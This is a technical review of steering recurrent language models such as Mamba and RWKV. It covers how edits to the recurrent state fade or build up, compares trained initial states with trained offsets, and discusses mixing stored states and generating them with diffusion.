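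The stronger edits appear to damage the output. With a multiplier of 1, the text-message vector already produces a message that hardly mentions dogs, and with a multiplier of 2 it produces only two words. The formal tale has a ruler who is half dog and half human, then drifts to a healer's illness. But the unsteered story rambles too, so it's hard to tell from one sample how much of the confusion the edit caused. The multipliers are also not comparable between pairs of instructions, since the vectors may differ in length.

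Selected samples also cannot show how often an edit works. If an edit worked 20 per cent of the time, a researcher who generated ten stories would have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success to publish. Paulo and colleagues do not report how many stories they generated for each vector.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, criticise the field's reliance on subjective demonstrations of this kind. In one of their examples, they steered Llama 2 towards short-sighted choices, but it still wrote that it would wait a year for a better car. The steering seemed to have failed, but the short-sighted and far-sighted options each had a probability of 0.39 at the deciding word, so another sample could easily have gone the other way. They propose measuring the probability the model assigns to fixed texts with and without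 steering. For the dog stories, one could compare the probabilities of a French story and its English translation before and after the edit, which would remove the randomness of sampling.

A full test would also have to measure how much steering damages the model's output. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) accepts a steering strength at a given layer only if a judge model rates more than 28 of 32 responses as sufficiently fluent. "U ok?" might pass such a check because it is fluent as a text message, but it doesn't fulfill a request for a story, so the test must also measure instruction-following. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes an evaluation suite that measures instruction-following, language quality, safety and how strongly the text expresses the intended concept.

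Paulo and colleagues did not compare their one-time edit with adding a residual vector at the same single token, or with a one-time edit on a transformer. Either might also have started the reply in French, so the stories do not show that the recurrent state is a better place for such an edit.

A story that stays in French also doesn't show that the edit lasted to the end, because the model reads its own output as it writes and would probably continue in French after a French opening without any steering. The edit's direct contribution tends to fade as the state decays, a problem that *State-offset Tuning* (2025) describes for changes to a model's initial state. To separate the edit's effect from that of the French text, one could make the edited model continue a fixed English opening and measure how much more likely the edit still makes French words after 10, 50 or 200 tokens.

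## How long an edit to the state lasts

A one-time edit to the recurrent state, like the one that made RWKV-v5 tell a dog story in French, fades as the model processes more tokens. When the later text is the same with and without the edit, the update rule gives the exact rate of fading. In free generation, the edit can also change the text, and the changed text can sustain the new behaviour even when little of the edit remains in the state.

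### Fading after a one-time edit

Suppose a researcher adds a vector d to the state of one Mamba layer, so that s_0 becomes s_0 + d. At the next token, the edited and unedited states differ by

[A_1 (s_0 + d) + B_1 x_1] − [A_1 s_0 + B_1 x_1] = A_1 d

The input is the same in both runs, so its term cancels. After n tokens the difference is

A_n A_(n−1) … A_1 d

If every decay factor equals a, an edit d becomes aⁿ d after n tokens. With a = 0.99, 37 per cent of the edit remains after 100 tokens and 0.7 per cent after 500. With a = 0.9, 35 per cent remains after 10 tokens. The half-life is ln 2 / (−ln a), which is 6.6 tokens for a = 0.9, 69 for 0.99 and 693 for 0.999.

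The layer's readout at token n changes by C_n times the remaining difference. An edit can therefore remain in the state, and even be readable there, but have no effect at token n if that product is zero.

In Mamba the decay factors depend on the text through the step size Δ_t. Since A_t = exp(Δ_t A), n tokens multiply the edit by exp(A (Δ_1 + … + Δ_n)), so its survival depends on the sum of the step sizes rather than directly on the number of tokens. For a state entry with A = −1, 37 per cent of the edit remains after a hundred tokens with a step size of 0.01, or after a single token with a step size of 1.

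The step sizes at a few tokens can determine whether a model retrieves a piece of information. Yarden and colleagues had a Mamba-2 model look up one number in a long phone book, and scaled the step sizes at the number's digits, about ten tokens. Accuracy was nearly perfect or nearly zero, depending on the scaling factor. The scaling changed how strongly the model wrote the number into its state, but they note that keeping it there also requires small step sizes at the entries that follow.

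An edit may change direction as well as size. In the original Mamba, each state entry decays at its own rate, so with decay factors of 0.99 and 0.9, an edit of (1, 1) becomes (0.90, 0.35) after 10 tokens and roughly (0.37, 0) after 100. Mamba-2 uses one decay factor for a whole head, so an edit keeps its direction within that head. Mamba-3 also rotates the state. In *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, Liang and Song (2026) write its update for each pair of state entries as a decay factor times a rotation whose angle depends on the input. At a constant 9 degrees per token, an edit would be at right angles to its original direction after 10 tokens and point the opposite way after 20. If the readout stayed the same, the edit would then push the output away from the intended behaviour.

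### Repeating the edit

The obvious remedy for fading is to add d again at every token. The accumulated edit is then

d + a d + a² d + … → d / (1 − a)

With a decay factor of 0.9 it approaches 10 times d, and with 0.99 it approaches 100 times d.

The researcher can instead add d only when the layer reads from the state, computing the readout from s_t + d but carrying the unedited s_t forward. This offset never enters the recurrence, so it neither fades nor builds up. For a decay factor of 0.99, the three schedules give these edit sizes, as multiples of d:

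| Tokens since the first edit | One-time edit | Edit written at every token | Offset at readout only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 63.8 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 99.3 | 1 |

If the researcher adds the edit at every token, a multiplier tuned on short answers could thus be far too strong for a long one. The entries that decay slowly also come to dominate the accumulated edit. For example, with decay factors of 0.99 and 0.9, an edit of (1, 1) builds up towards (100, 10).

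Rotation limits this build-up. With a decay factor of 0.99 and a constant 9-degree turn per token, successive edits partly cancel, and their sum levels off at about 6.4 times d, compared with 100 times d without rotation. Liang and Song observed a related effect in trained Mamba-3 models. When they removed the rotation, the retained content lined up more closely with incoming updates and the states grew larger.

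An intermediate schedule renews the edit at intervals. If the state retains 0.99 of the edit at each token, adding d every 50 tokens eventually keeps the edit between about 1.5 and 2.5 times the size of d. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used such a schedule on a transformer's residual stream, adding one fixed vector at paragraph breaks to discourage the model from rechecking its work. With this steering, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 45.8 per cent fewer tokens on the GSM8K mathematics test and lost 0.82 percentage points of accuracy.

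Ordinary steering of the residual stream also builds up in the state, because the steering vector is part of what the recurrent layers above it write. Leaving aside its effect on the layer's coefficients, suppose the vector adds a constant u to the input of a Mamba state entry, and write B_t = Δ b. The state then gains Δ b u at every token, which accumulates to

Δ b u / (1 − exp(Δ A)) ≈ b u / |A|

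when the steps are small. The step size cancels, so it controls how quickly the state fills but hardly affects the final level. With A = −1 and b = 1, the contribution approaches 1.05 u for a step size of 0.1 and 1.005 u for a step size of 0.01. A vector added directly to the state at every token has no such compensation. It would approach 10.5 times its size in the first case and about 100 times in the second. So a multiplier that is safe for residual-stream steering may be much too large for an edit that enters the state at every token.

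When residual steering stops, the part that has built up in the state fades at the same rate as a one-time edit.

### A trained initial state and a trained offset

The closest thing to an experimental comparison of a fading edit with a constant one is *State-offset Tuning*, a fine-tuning paper by Kang, Galim and colleagues. It adapted Mamba and Mamba-2 to specific tasks by training a small set of added numbers while leaving the models' weights unchanged.

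They began with prefix tuning, which puts trained virtual tokens in front of the text. In a state-space layer these tokens can influence later text only through the state they leave behind, so prefix tuning can do no more than a freely chosen initial state would. Initial State Tuning trains that state, h', directly. It changes the readout at token t by

C_t A_t A_(t−1) … A_1 h'

which is the formula for a one-time edit made before the first token. State-offset Tuning removes the decay factors and changes the readout by C_t h' at every token. A cheaper variant adds a trained constant y' to the readout itself, so the change no longer depends on C_t. This variant resembles an ordinary steering vector applied inside the layer.

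Kang and colleagues tested the methods on Spider (turning English questions into database queries), SAMSum (summarising dialogues), DART (turning structured data into text) and GLUE (a collection of language-understanding tasks). Higher scores are better:

| Model and task | Prefix tuning | Trained initial state | Offset to the state | Offset to the readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 1.4B, Spider, accuracy | 39.7 | 51.8 | 57.4 | 53.0 |
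| Mamba 2.8B, Spider, accuracy | 45.1 | 59.7 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B, Spider, accuracy | 47.4 | 54.3 | 58.5 | 43.6 |
| Mamba 1.4B, SAMSum, ROUGE-1 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 50.6 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B, SAMSum, ROUGE-1 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 48.8 | 50.3 |
| Mamba 130M, DART, BLEU | 42.5 | 46.2 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| Mamba-2 130M, DART, BLEU | 46.5 | 37.2 | 46.3 | 38.7 |
| Mamba 130M, GLUE, average | 68.6 | 77.4 | 78.5 | 77.7 |

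(ROUGE-1 and BLEU measure word overlap with reference texts.)

The trained initial state and the constant offset to the state have the same number of trained parameters, which makes the comparison fair. They each make up 0.19 to 0.45 per cent of the model's parameters for Mamba, and 1.84 and 3.53 per cent for the two Mamba-2 models, which have larger states. The constant offset did better in seven of the eight comparisons. It led by four to six points on Spider and by about one point in the other Mamba tests. The offset to the readout needs only 0.01 to 0.03 per cent of the parameters, yet it beat the trained initial state on Spider in both Mamba models. In Mamba-2, it did much worse on Spider.

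The choice of questions alone probably doesn't explain the Spider gaps. With 1,034 validation questions and an accuracy near 55 per cent, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. But Kang and colleagues ran each experiment once and reported the score from the best training epoch on the validation set, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

It is also unclear whether fading causes the gap. If it does, the trained initial state should fall further behind as the text gets longer. Spider's harder questions require more complex queries, which tend to be longer, but the lead of the constant offset does not grow steadily with difficulty:

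| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 1.4B | −0.4 | +8.8 | +9.7 | +1.2 |
| Mamba 2.8B | +6.8 | +3.6 | +8.0 | +4.9 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | +5.9 | +4.4 | −0.8 | +6.6 |

Difficulty is only a rough proxy for length, and the initial state has to persist through the whole prompt before the model starts its answer. Sorting the questions by total text length would be a better test, and sorting them by the sum of the step sizes would be better still.

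The trained initial state did fairly well for an edit that is supposed to fade. Training may explain this, because gradient descent can place the useful content in slowly decaying entries or choose a state that changes how the model processes the start of the prompt. A contrastive state vector is instead a difference of means, which reflects what distinguishes two sets of examples, whether or not it lies in slowly decaying entries. We therefore can't infer from these results how long a contrastive edit works, or whether a contrastive vector would steer better as a constant offset.

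Hybrid models may not have the same difficulty with early tokens. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models* (Galim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares prompt tuning, which adds trained virtual tokens only at the model's input, with LoRA, which trains small corrections to the weight matrices. On Spider, prompt tuning scored 43.6 with Mamba, against 57.5 for LoRA on the linear projections. With Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, prompt tuning scored 74.9 and LoRA 69.3. Jamba's attention layers have direct access to the virtual tokens, which could account for the reversal. But on DART, prompt tuning with Jamba had a BLEU score of only 6.3, against 37.8 for LoRA, so access to early tokens cannot be the only factor.

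### Erasure under the delta rule

In RWKV-v5 only decay removes an edit from the state. In Gated DeltaNet, new writes remove it too. If E is the edit to the state matrix, the update rule gives

E_t = α_t E_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

The term with the new value cancels, as the input term did in Mamba. For a key of length 1, the part of the edit stored under that key is multiplied by α_t (1 − β_t), while the part stored under a perpendicular key is multiplied only by α_t.

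For example, suppose a layer has a decay factor of 0.99 and a write gate of 0.5, and an edit adds (0, 4) to what it retrieves for the query (1, 0). After ten tokens with the key (0, 1), the edit still adds (0, 3.62), even if those tokens' queries read it. After ten tokens with the key (1, 0), it adds only (0, 0.0035), because each write under that key erases half of what is left of the edit.

When a token's key partly overlaps with the edit's key, the token erases part of the edit and can leave a trace of it under another key, with the opposite sign. Suppose the token has the key (0.6, 0.8), a write gate of 1 and no decay. The edit's contribution for the query (1, 0) falls from (0, 4) to (0, 2.56). For the query (0, 1), where the edit previously added nothing, it now adds (0, −1.92).

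Research on compressing recurrent states has measured this process, because a rounding error in the state follows the same recurrence as a steering edit. In *STEPQuant*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) store the state with fewer bits to save memory, which introduces a rounding error at every token. They prove that the update cannot make an existing error larger if the keys have length at most 1, the gates lie between 0 and 1, and the runs with and without the error have the same inputs and gates.

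To measure how much erasure contributes, Yao and colleagues recorded the keys, values, queries and gates of 32 heads in Qwen3.8-27B as it processed four texts. They introduced a single rounding error at step 256 and followed it through the remaining 7,936 updates. They also ran a version in which the delta rule did not erase the error, so only decay could reduce it. Without erasure, the total squared error in the heads' outputs was 27 times as large for a 6-bit rounding error and 19 times as large for an 8-bit one. Erasure therefore removed most of the error's effect in these heads. The figures are totals over thousands of tokens, so they do not give a half-life.

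A steering edit could last longer than a rounding error or fade sooner. Rounding errors are spread over the state, while a state vector computed from the last token of a prompt is stored mostly under that token's keys. The model will soon overwrite the edit if similar keys keep recurring in the reply, but if none appear, only decay will reduce it.

Lifetimes also vary between parts of the state. Yao and colleagues computed the half-life implied by decay alone for all 2,304 recurrent heads of Qwen3.8-27B, then simulated 6-bit rounding at every token. Heads with longer half-lives accumulated more error (rank correlation 0.80), and the longest-lived quarter held 52.5 per cent of the total squared error. In Kimi-Linear, a hybrid model with a separate decay factor for each key channel, the longest-lived quarter of the channels held 78.8 per cent. The ranking by half-life was nearly the same on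 encyclopedia articles, web text and programming problems (rank correlations of at least 0.98), so a researcher could choose long-lived heads in advance for a lasting edit.

Where an edit is made also affects its strength. Yao and colleagues introduced errors of equal size in different key channels and measured the squared error at the next readout. In Qwen, the squared error was 117 times as large for the eighth of channels with the greatest expected impact as for the eighth with the least, or about 11 times as large without squaring. Differences in lifetime cannot explain this gap, because they compared channels within single heads, where all channels share one decay factor.

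The same experiments suggest how much damage repeated disturbances can do. With 6-bit rounding at every token, Qwen's average accuracy fell from 80.6 to 45.0 per cent on seven tasks with long answers, but only from 87.8 to 82.5 per cent on six short tasks. The tasks differ in more than length, but Yao and colleagues also measured Qwen's prediction loss over 6,144 tokens of fixed text. The extra loss from 6-bit rounding rose from 0.10 in the first 256 predictions to 2.10 in the last 256.

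A constant edit added to the state at every token builds up faster than random errors, because its contributions all point the same way. With a decay factor of 0.99 and no erasure, independent errors of equal size accumulate to about 7 times the size of one error, while the edit accumulates to 100 times the size of a single addition. Tests with short answers could therefore miss serious damage from such an edit.

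### Other layers and the model's own text

The fading formula is exact for the lowest edited layer as long as the text does not change. The edit does not affect the layers below, which supply this layer's inputs, so its decay factors and writes are the same as in the unedited run.

The edited layer's output enters the residual stream and changes what the layers above write, how fast their states decay and what they retrieve. An edit to a state that decays quickly can therefore persist in a higher layer's state that decays more slowly. Suppose a lower layer has a decay factor of 0.9, and a layer above it has a decay factor of 0.99 and, at each token, adds to its own state a hundredth of what remains of the edit in the lower layer. After 100 tokens, the lower layer retains 0.003 per cent of the original edit, while the upper layer holds about 4 per cent. In a hybrid model, the attention layers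 can also store the changed activations in their key-value cache, where they do not decay.

Once the model generates its own text, the edit can change the inputs to every layer, including those below it. A French opening can keep a story in French by itself, so the behaviour could last for the rest of the answer even if the edit's half-life is only seven tokens. If the first few words happen to lead the model to continue in English, the edit could also appear to fail early while much of it is still in the state.

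### One-time edits in transformers

Experiments on transformers show that a brief intervention can influence a long answer. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, made the transformer equivalent of a one-time state edit. They built pairs of prompts containing worked examples, one with step-by-step reasoning and the other with only the final answers. They computed the mean difference between the pairs' cached keys at the last prompt token, and did the same for the cached values. They then added multiples of these differences to one token's cache entry in every layer before the model began its answer.

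An edited entry in an attention cache does not decay, because the model never updates it. Its influence depends on its attention weight at later tokens. If attention were spread evenly, that weight would fall from 1/100 in a cache of 100 tokens to 1/600 after another 500 tokens, leaving a sixth of the original influence. Over the same 500 tokens, a recurrent edit with a decay factor of 0.99 per token would fall to 0.7 per cent of its original size. The cached entry's weight can also rise again at a later token, but later tokens cannot recover what has decayed from a recurrent state.

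The steered models wrote much longer answers. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 156 tokens without steering, 175 when asked to think step by step, and 297 with the edited cache. Accuracy changes varied by benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the edited cache raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 74.3 to 79.3 per cent, compared with 74.2 per cent under CAA. On GSM8K, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 68.5 to 67.2 per cent.

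Belitsky and colleagues also extracted vectors for five styles of reasoning and tested each on 20 questions with a 360-million-parameter model. The answers had the intended structure 90 to 95 per cent of the time for three styles, but only 35 and 15 per cent for the other two. Some of these styles show in an answer's opening words, such as "Just like", which could then set the pattern for the rest, so the results don't separate the lasting influence of the cache from that of the text already generated.

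Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered the residual stream for only one to five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. They tested four transformers from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families on safety, sentiment, politeness and two answer formats. These short interventions often gave much of the control that steering at every token gives, with less harm to general ability. The format tests are the most relevant to persistence because the model had to solve a mathematics problem before giving its final answer, either in a box or in plain text. The steered behaviour therefore appeared well after steering had ended.

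For OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also compared short interventions with steering whose strength fell linearly or exponentially during the answer. The exponential schedule roughly imitates a fading state edit. The gradual schedules gave stronger control in some settings, but did not consistently improve on a short intervention in both control and ability. Steering can therefore be useful without being constant, at least in a transformer. Zhu and Zhu write that their experiments do not show whether the altered activations or the generated text carry the effect forward.

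*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) provides less favourable evidence. It reports that an intervention at one token of a transformer has little effect on the internal state at the next step, and recommends repeating the intervention. But both the edit and the next-step measurement were at layer 16. Editing that layer's output can change the same layer's activation at the next token only if it changes which token the model generates. The edit's effect through the cache first appears in higher layers, so the measurement misses it.

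The effects of repeated steering can build up in transformers too, since every steered token leaves altered keys and values in the cache. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B in 20-turn conversations, keeping the cache between turns. With CAA, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended topic fell from 36 to 10 per cent as the model got stuck repeating itself. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91 to 71 per cent.

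Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how a steering effect in a recurrent model changes with the number of tokens since the edit. The decay formulas and rounding errors describe what happens to the edit in the state, and the fine-tuning scores average over whole answers. The test suggested earlier for the dog stories, in which the edited model continues a fixed English opening, would measure this change. The opposite test, in which an unedited model continues a story begun by the edited model, would show how much the generated text contributes. If the unedited model continues in French as reliably as the edited one, the text alone is enough to sustain the behaviour from that point.

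## Storing, mixing and generating whole states

A researcher can also save a model's whole state after it reads a text and later start the model from that state. In *State Soup*, Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) asked whether such states can serve as task vectors, which make a model perform a task without new worked examples. They stored, retrieved and averaged the states of a pretrained Mamba-2.8B without fine-tuning. They call their evidence preliminary, but several groups have since studied mixed states in more depth.

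When a model reloads a single saved state, it continues exactly as if it had just read the text. The state has to include the last few inputs to each layer's short convolution, as Liu, Achille and colleagues (2025) point out in *PICASO*. Gopal, Pirbadian and colleagues (2026) tested reloading in *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models*, using a 1.2-billion-parameter recurrent model and 1,000 questions about short passages. The model answered 58.2 per cent of the questions exactly right when it read the passage, 58.0 per cent when it started from a stored state, and 56.4 per cent when it started from a weighted average of three stored states.

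### A library of tasks

Pióro and colleagues used six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming capital cities, translating English words into French, and forming past tenses and plurals. Each example was a line with a question, an arrow and an answer, such as "Poland → Warsaw". For every task they stored ten states, each taken after the model had read 32 examples.

To choose a stored state for a new query, they ran the model on a few fresh examples and compared the resulting state with each stored one by cosine similarity at layer 32 of 64. After two examples, the most similar stored state reliably came from the right task, whereas a random choice would be right one time in six. For some tasks, one example was enough.

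This success may depend more on vocabulary than on the task. A list of French translations and a list of capital cities use different words, so a state that recorded only the kinds of words in the text would also lead to the right entry. In a two-dimensional plot that places similar states close together, states formed clusters by task even for tasks that Mamba could not learn. Pióro and colleagues take this as a sign that the essence of a task is easy to read from the state, but shared vocabulary would produce the same clusters.

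### Averaging states

To mix n states, Pióro and colleagues took their plain mean:

s_mix = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

In one experiment, researchers divided 32 examples into equal groups, had the model read each group separately and averaged the final states. They then tested the model with the averaged state on up to 500 new questions per task. Averaging 32 one-example states worked poorly, but averaging eight four-example states worked as well as reading all 32 examples in sequence, or slightly better.

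The mean suits this purpose because all eight states come from the same task. Averaging preserves what the states share and reduces anything found in only one of them, such as a particular word pair, to an eighth of its strength. Single examples may have failed because one example doesn't show which pattern will repeat, so the resulting state may contain little about the task.

In another test, the model read a few examples, and Pióro and colleagues averaged its state with the most similar one from the library. Accuracy rose, especially when the model had read very few examples. But the stored state came from 32 examples, so the mixture drew on far more examples than the baseline did. Comparing the mixture with the stored state alone would show whether mixing improves on retrieval.

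Pióro and colleagues also mixed states from two tasks, counting in English up to fourteen and translating English into French. From the mixed state, the model continued with "quinze", the French for fifteen. This is the result most like steering, since the output combines a property of each context. However, it is a single example, with the weights of the two states chosen to make it work, and they say they have no quantitative support for it yet.

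For ordinary text, where order matters, they tried a mixture that follows the recurrence. They multiplied the first passage's state by the second passage's decay factors, then added the second passage's state. To test this, they split each of 10,000 news texts into three chunks of 100 tokens and measured how well the model predicted the third chunk from different starting states. The decay-weighted mixture of the first two chunks' states gave better predictions than their plain mean or the second chunk's state alone, but reading both chunks in sequence gave the best predictions.

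A plain mean of two chunks' states includes half of each chunk's contribution in every entry. When the model reads the chunks in sequence, the final state includes the second chunk's full contribution, while the first chunk's contribution decays at a rate specific to each entry.

### Where linearity stops

Pióro and colleagues justify mixing states by the linearity of the recurrence. If a layer receives the same inputs whether it starts from state s_A, from s_B or from their mean, the state that started from the mean remains the mean of the other two, and its readout is the mean of their readouts. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Memory Caching* that mixing memories is equivalent to mixing their outputs when the memory is a matrix, but not when it is a small nonlinear network.

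A whole Mamba model is nonlinear even though each layer's memory is linear, because the readout of one layer changes the inputs and coefficients of the next. Suppose a layer's readout is 2 after one context and −2 after another, and the next layer receives it as its input x. That layer writes B_t x to its state, where B_t depends on x. If B_t = x, the write is x², which is 4 after either context. The average of the two writes is also 4, but averaging the first layer's two states gives a readout of 0 and therefore a write of 0.

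The error is small when the contexts have similar effects. With readouts of 2 and 1.8, the writes are 4 and 3.24, which average 3.62, and the mixed state gives 1.9² = 3.61. This is another reason to expect mixing states from the same task to work better than mixing counting with French.

Reading texts separately also loses connections between them. *Weighted State Souping for Efficient Long-Context Retrieval* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the extreme case where the model reads every token separately. "Egypt Cairo Poland Warsaw" and "Egypt Warsaw Poland Cairo" then produce the same four states and therefore the same mean, so no model could tell from the mean which city belongs to which country. Longer chunks keep such pairs together, but the upper layers still cannot use one chunk to interpret another while reading it.

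### What later experiments found

Liu and colleagues extended decay-weighted mixing to many passages. Because the result depends on the order of the passages, they average it over different orders. They argue that states mix well only when they are close together, and that this averaging brings them closer. For example, if two passages have states 2 and 6 and each multiplies earlier content by 0.9, the two orders give 0.9 × 2 + 6 = 7.8 and 0.9 × 6 + 2 = 7.4, which are much closer together than 2 and 6.

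Their mean is 7.6, while the plain mean of the original states is 4. So the method also keeps each passage near full strength, which could explain part of its advantage. Liu and colleagues tested it on Mamba-2 2.7B, with passages from WikiText (encyclopedia articles) and MSMARCO (search questions with relevant passages). Lower loss means better prediction:

| Starting state | WikiText, reduction in loss | MSMARCO, loss | MSMARCO, loss after fine-tuning |
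|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | – | 2.42 | 1.79 |
| Plain mean | 8.5% | 2.04 | 1.20 |
| Decay-weighted, one order | 9.2% | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| Decay-weighted, averaged over orders | 10.1% | 1.52 | 0.65 |
| Passages read in sequence | 11.1% | 1.42 | 0.65 |

Without fine-tuning, the plain mean gave 38 per cent of the benefit of reading the MSMARCO passages in sequence, and the averaged decay-weighted state gave 90 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the model never having learned to use mixed states, since no text would have produced them. Fine-tuning on mixed states closed the gap.

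A model that has not been fine-tuned retrieves few specific facts from a plain average of states. Jafari, Bergen and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models*, tested a pretrained 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on questions that require facts from two documents, which were supplied along with three irrelevant ones. The model answered 8.5 per cent of the questions exactly right after reading the documents in sequence, 2.6 per cent from the mean of their states, and 2.4 per cent with no documents. After fine-tuning, it answered 47.8 per cent from the mean state and 49.0 per cent after sequential reading.

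Jafari and colleagues also fine-tuned only the copy of the model that uses the mean state, leaving the copy that reads the documents unchanged. Accuracy rose to 38.8 per cent, compared with 18.8 per cent for a model fine-tuned and tested on questions without documents. The mean of ordinary states therefore contains much of the necessary information, but the pretrained model makes little use of it. An edit to a state could fail for the same reason, even if the edited state contains what the researcher intended.

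They tried the same averaging on the key-value caches of Llama 3 8B, a transformer. After fine-tuning, the model answered 0.53 per cent of questions correctly from the averaged caches of ten documents, against 48.5 per cent when it read the documents in sequence. The averaged version was fine-tuned at a learning rate ten times lower, which may have contributed to the gap. Averaging caches also combines entries that share a position in unrelated texts.

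Tong and colleagues replaced the plain mean with a weighted one, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-2 learns to favor the documents relevant to a question. Its accuracy stayed nearly constant as they added irrelevant documents, while accuracy fell with plain averaging and sequential reading. They write that mixing requires training, but State Soup and *PICASO* both report gains without it.

Newer recurrent layers need a different mixing rule. In Gated DeltaNet, a later passage erases part of what earlier ones stored, so adding states gives the wrong result even within one layer. *HYPIC* (2026) describes a rule that is exact for a single layer. *LinearKV* (2026) explains that in hybrid models, one can join the attention layers' caches across texts, but not the recurrent states.

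### Generating a state from a description

In *DREAMSTATE*, Xiao (2026) trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to generate states instead of collecting them from text. The model produces the state of a single layer of RWKV-7 0.1B from a numerical summary of a prompt.

Xiao ran RWKV-7 on many texts and saved the final states. During training, the network receives a state s mixed with random noise ε,

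noisy state = √a · s + √(1 − a) · ε

and learns to predict the noise. Here a sets how much of the original state remains. For instance, if a = 0.64, s = 2 and ε = 1, the noisy value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. A network that correctly predicts the noise makes it possible to recover s = (2.2 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 2. To generate a new state, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt.

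The evidence that this controls behaviour is very thin. Xiao plotted real states after prompts such as "Act as a Nutritionist", and prompts for similar roles formed clusters. As with State Soup, similar wording could explain this, and the plot says nothing about generated states. The only test of generated states is a table of three short text samples, for a prompt that asks for a storyteller and a story about perseverance:

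| Starting state | Output | Xiao's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Real state from a generic context | Advice about speaking to an audience | Fails to follow the prompt |
| Generated from the storyteller prompt | Muddled advice on creating ideas | Right persona, wrong topic |
| Generated by blending two prompts | A remark about a desert that changes over time | Successful |

None of the three tells a story. The second prompt in the blend was about a desert, so the desert in the output suggests some influence from the state, but one sample is not enough to establish this. Xiao reports no success rate, fluency score or repeated samples. The most useful baseline would have been a real state from the storyteller prompt, because that is what a generated state is meant to imitate. It is also unclear what the states of the other layers contained.

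Xiao blended the prompts by interpolating the starting noise rather than the finished states. This could avoid a weakness of State Soup's method, which is that a plain mean of two real states may resemble neither. The network turns the blended noise into something that resembles the states it was trained on. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same contexts. In a separate part of the paper, Xiao generates some of the model's weights and tests only whether training is stable.

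### Whole states and difference vectors

Mixing two states is closely related to the state steering of Paulo and colleagues. If s is the current state, s' a stored state and w the weight of the stored one, then

(1 − w) s + w s' = s + w (s' − s)

So mixing adds a difference vector that contains every difference between the two contexts, whereas a contrastive state vector comes from two contexts that ideally differ in only one property.

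Suppose three state entries represent how strongly the context favors French, how strongly it favors a list format, and a fact from the conversation. The current state is (0, 1, 4), and a stored state from translation examples is (2, 3, 0). Mixing them equally gives (1, 2, 2), which adds some French but also strengthens the list format and halves the entry for the fact. If matching examples without translation give (0, 3, 0), subtracting that from the stored state gives the contrastive vector (2, 0, 0). Adding this vector to the current state gives (2, 1, 4), which changes only the language. Real states do not separate properties so neatly, and the contrastive vector isolates the language only to the extent that the two sets of examples match in other respects.

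A whole state is better than a steering vector for restoring an entire context, because reloading it is exact and requires no matched examples or multiplier. It suits switching tasks more than changing one aspect of a conversation while keeping the rest the same.

For their cluster plots, Pióro and colleagues made versions of the tasks with shuffled answers, which keep the vocabulary and format but remove the relation between question and answer. Subtracting the state from a shuffled version from the state from the normal one might isolate the task and give a contrastive task vector, but they did not try this.

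Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested a narrower kind of task vector in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*. They averaged the outputs of individual heads at the last token of prompts with worked examples, then added these averages at the last token of prompts without examples. The vectors had an important effect on Mamba 1.4B but little effect on Mamba-2 1.3B. In two hybrid models, the useful vectors came mainly from the attention layers. Wang and colleagues suspect that Mamba-2 learns from examples by a different mechanism. Repeating State Soup's task experiments on Mamba-2 would show whether a whole state can transfer a task in a model where these vectors have little effect.

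## Scaling activations inside Mamba to raise benchmark scores

A researcher can multiply a model's existing activations instead of adding a direction to them. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, multiplied most of the activations in one layer of a small Mamba model by 5 or 2, and report higher scores on a range of benchmarks. They wanted to make the model generally better at its tasks, whereas CAA aims at one chosen behaviour. Several of their tables conflict with one another, so the size and cause of the gain are uncertain.

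### Multiplying instead of adding

Multiplying an activation h by a factor c gives

h' = c·h = h + (c − 1)·h

so a factor of 5 adds four times the current value. Unlike in CAA, the push depends on the activation itself. If the factor of 5 applies to the first coordinate, (2, 1) moves to (10, 1), while (−2, 1) moves the opposite way, to (−10, 1), and (0, 1) stays where it is. Scaling strengthens whatever the layer has computed for the current text, and it cannot introduce anything that is absent.

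Mohan and colleagues give two descriptions of where they intervene. Their algorithm multiplies a vector with one value per token in each of 768 channels. This shape matches the mixer output rather than the Mamba state, which has several entries per channel. A diagram instead marks the projection that computes the step size Δ_t. Multiplying the mixer output does not change the layer's own state, but multiplying a step size of 0.1 by 5 would change it a great deal, because an entry with A = −1 would keep 61 per cent of its old content at each token instead of 90 per cent.

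### Choosing the layer, the activations and the factors

The main model is Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers, numbered from 0. To choose a layer, Mohan and colleagues used stochastic parameter decomposition, a method that splits a model's weights into many components, only a few of which matter for any one input. For each layer, they computed the entropy of the components' contributions, which is high when the contributions are spread evenly and zero when only one component contributes. Entropy was about 1.04 in layers 0 to 18 and peaked at about 1.21 in layer 20, which they call a bottleneck.

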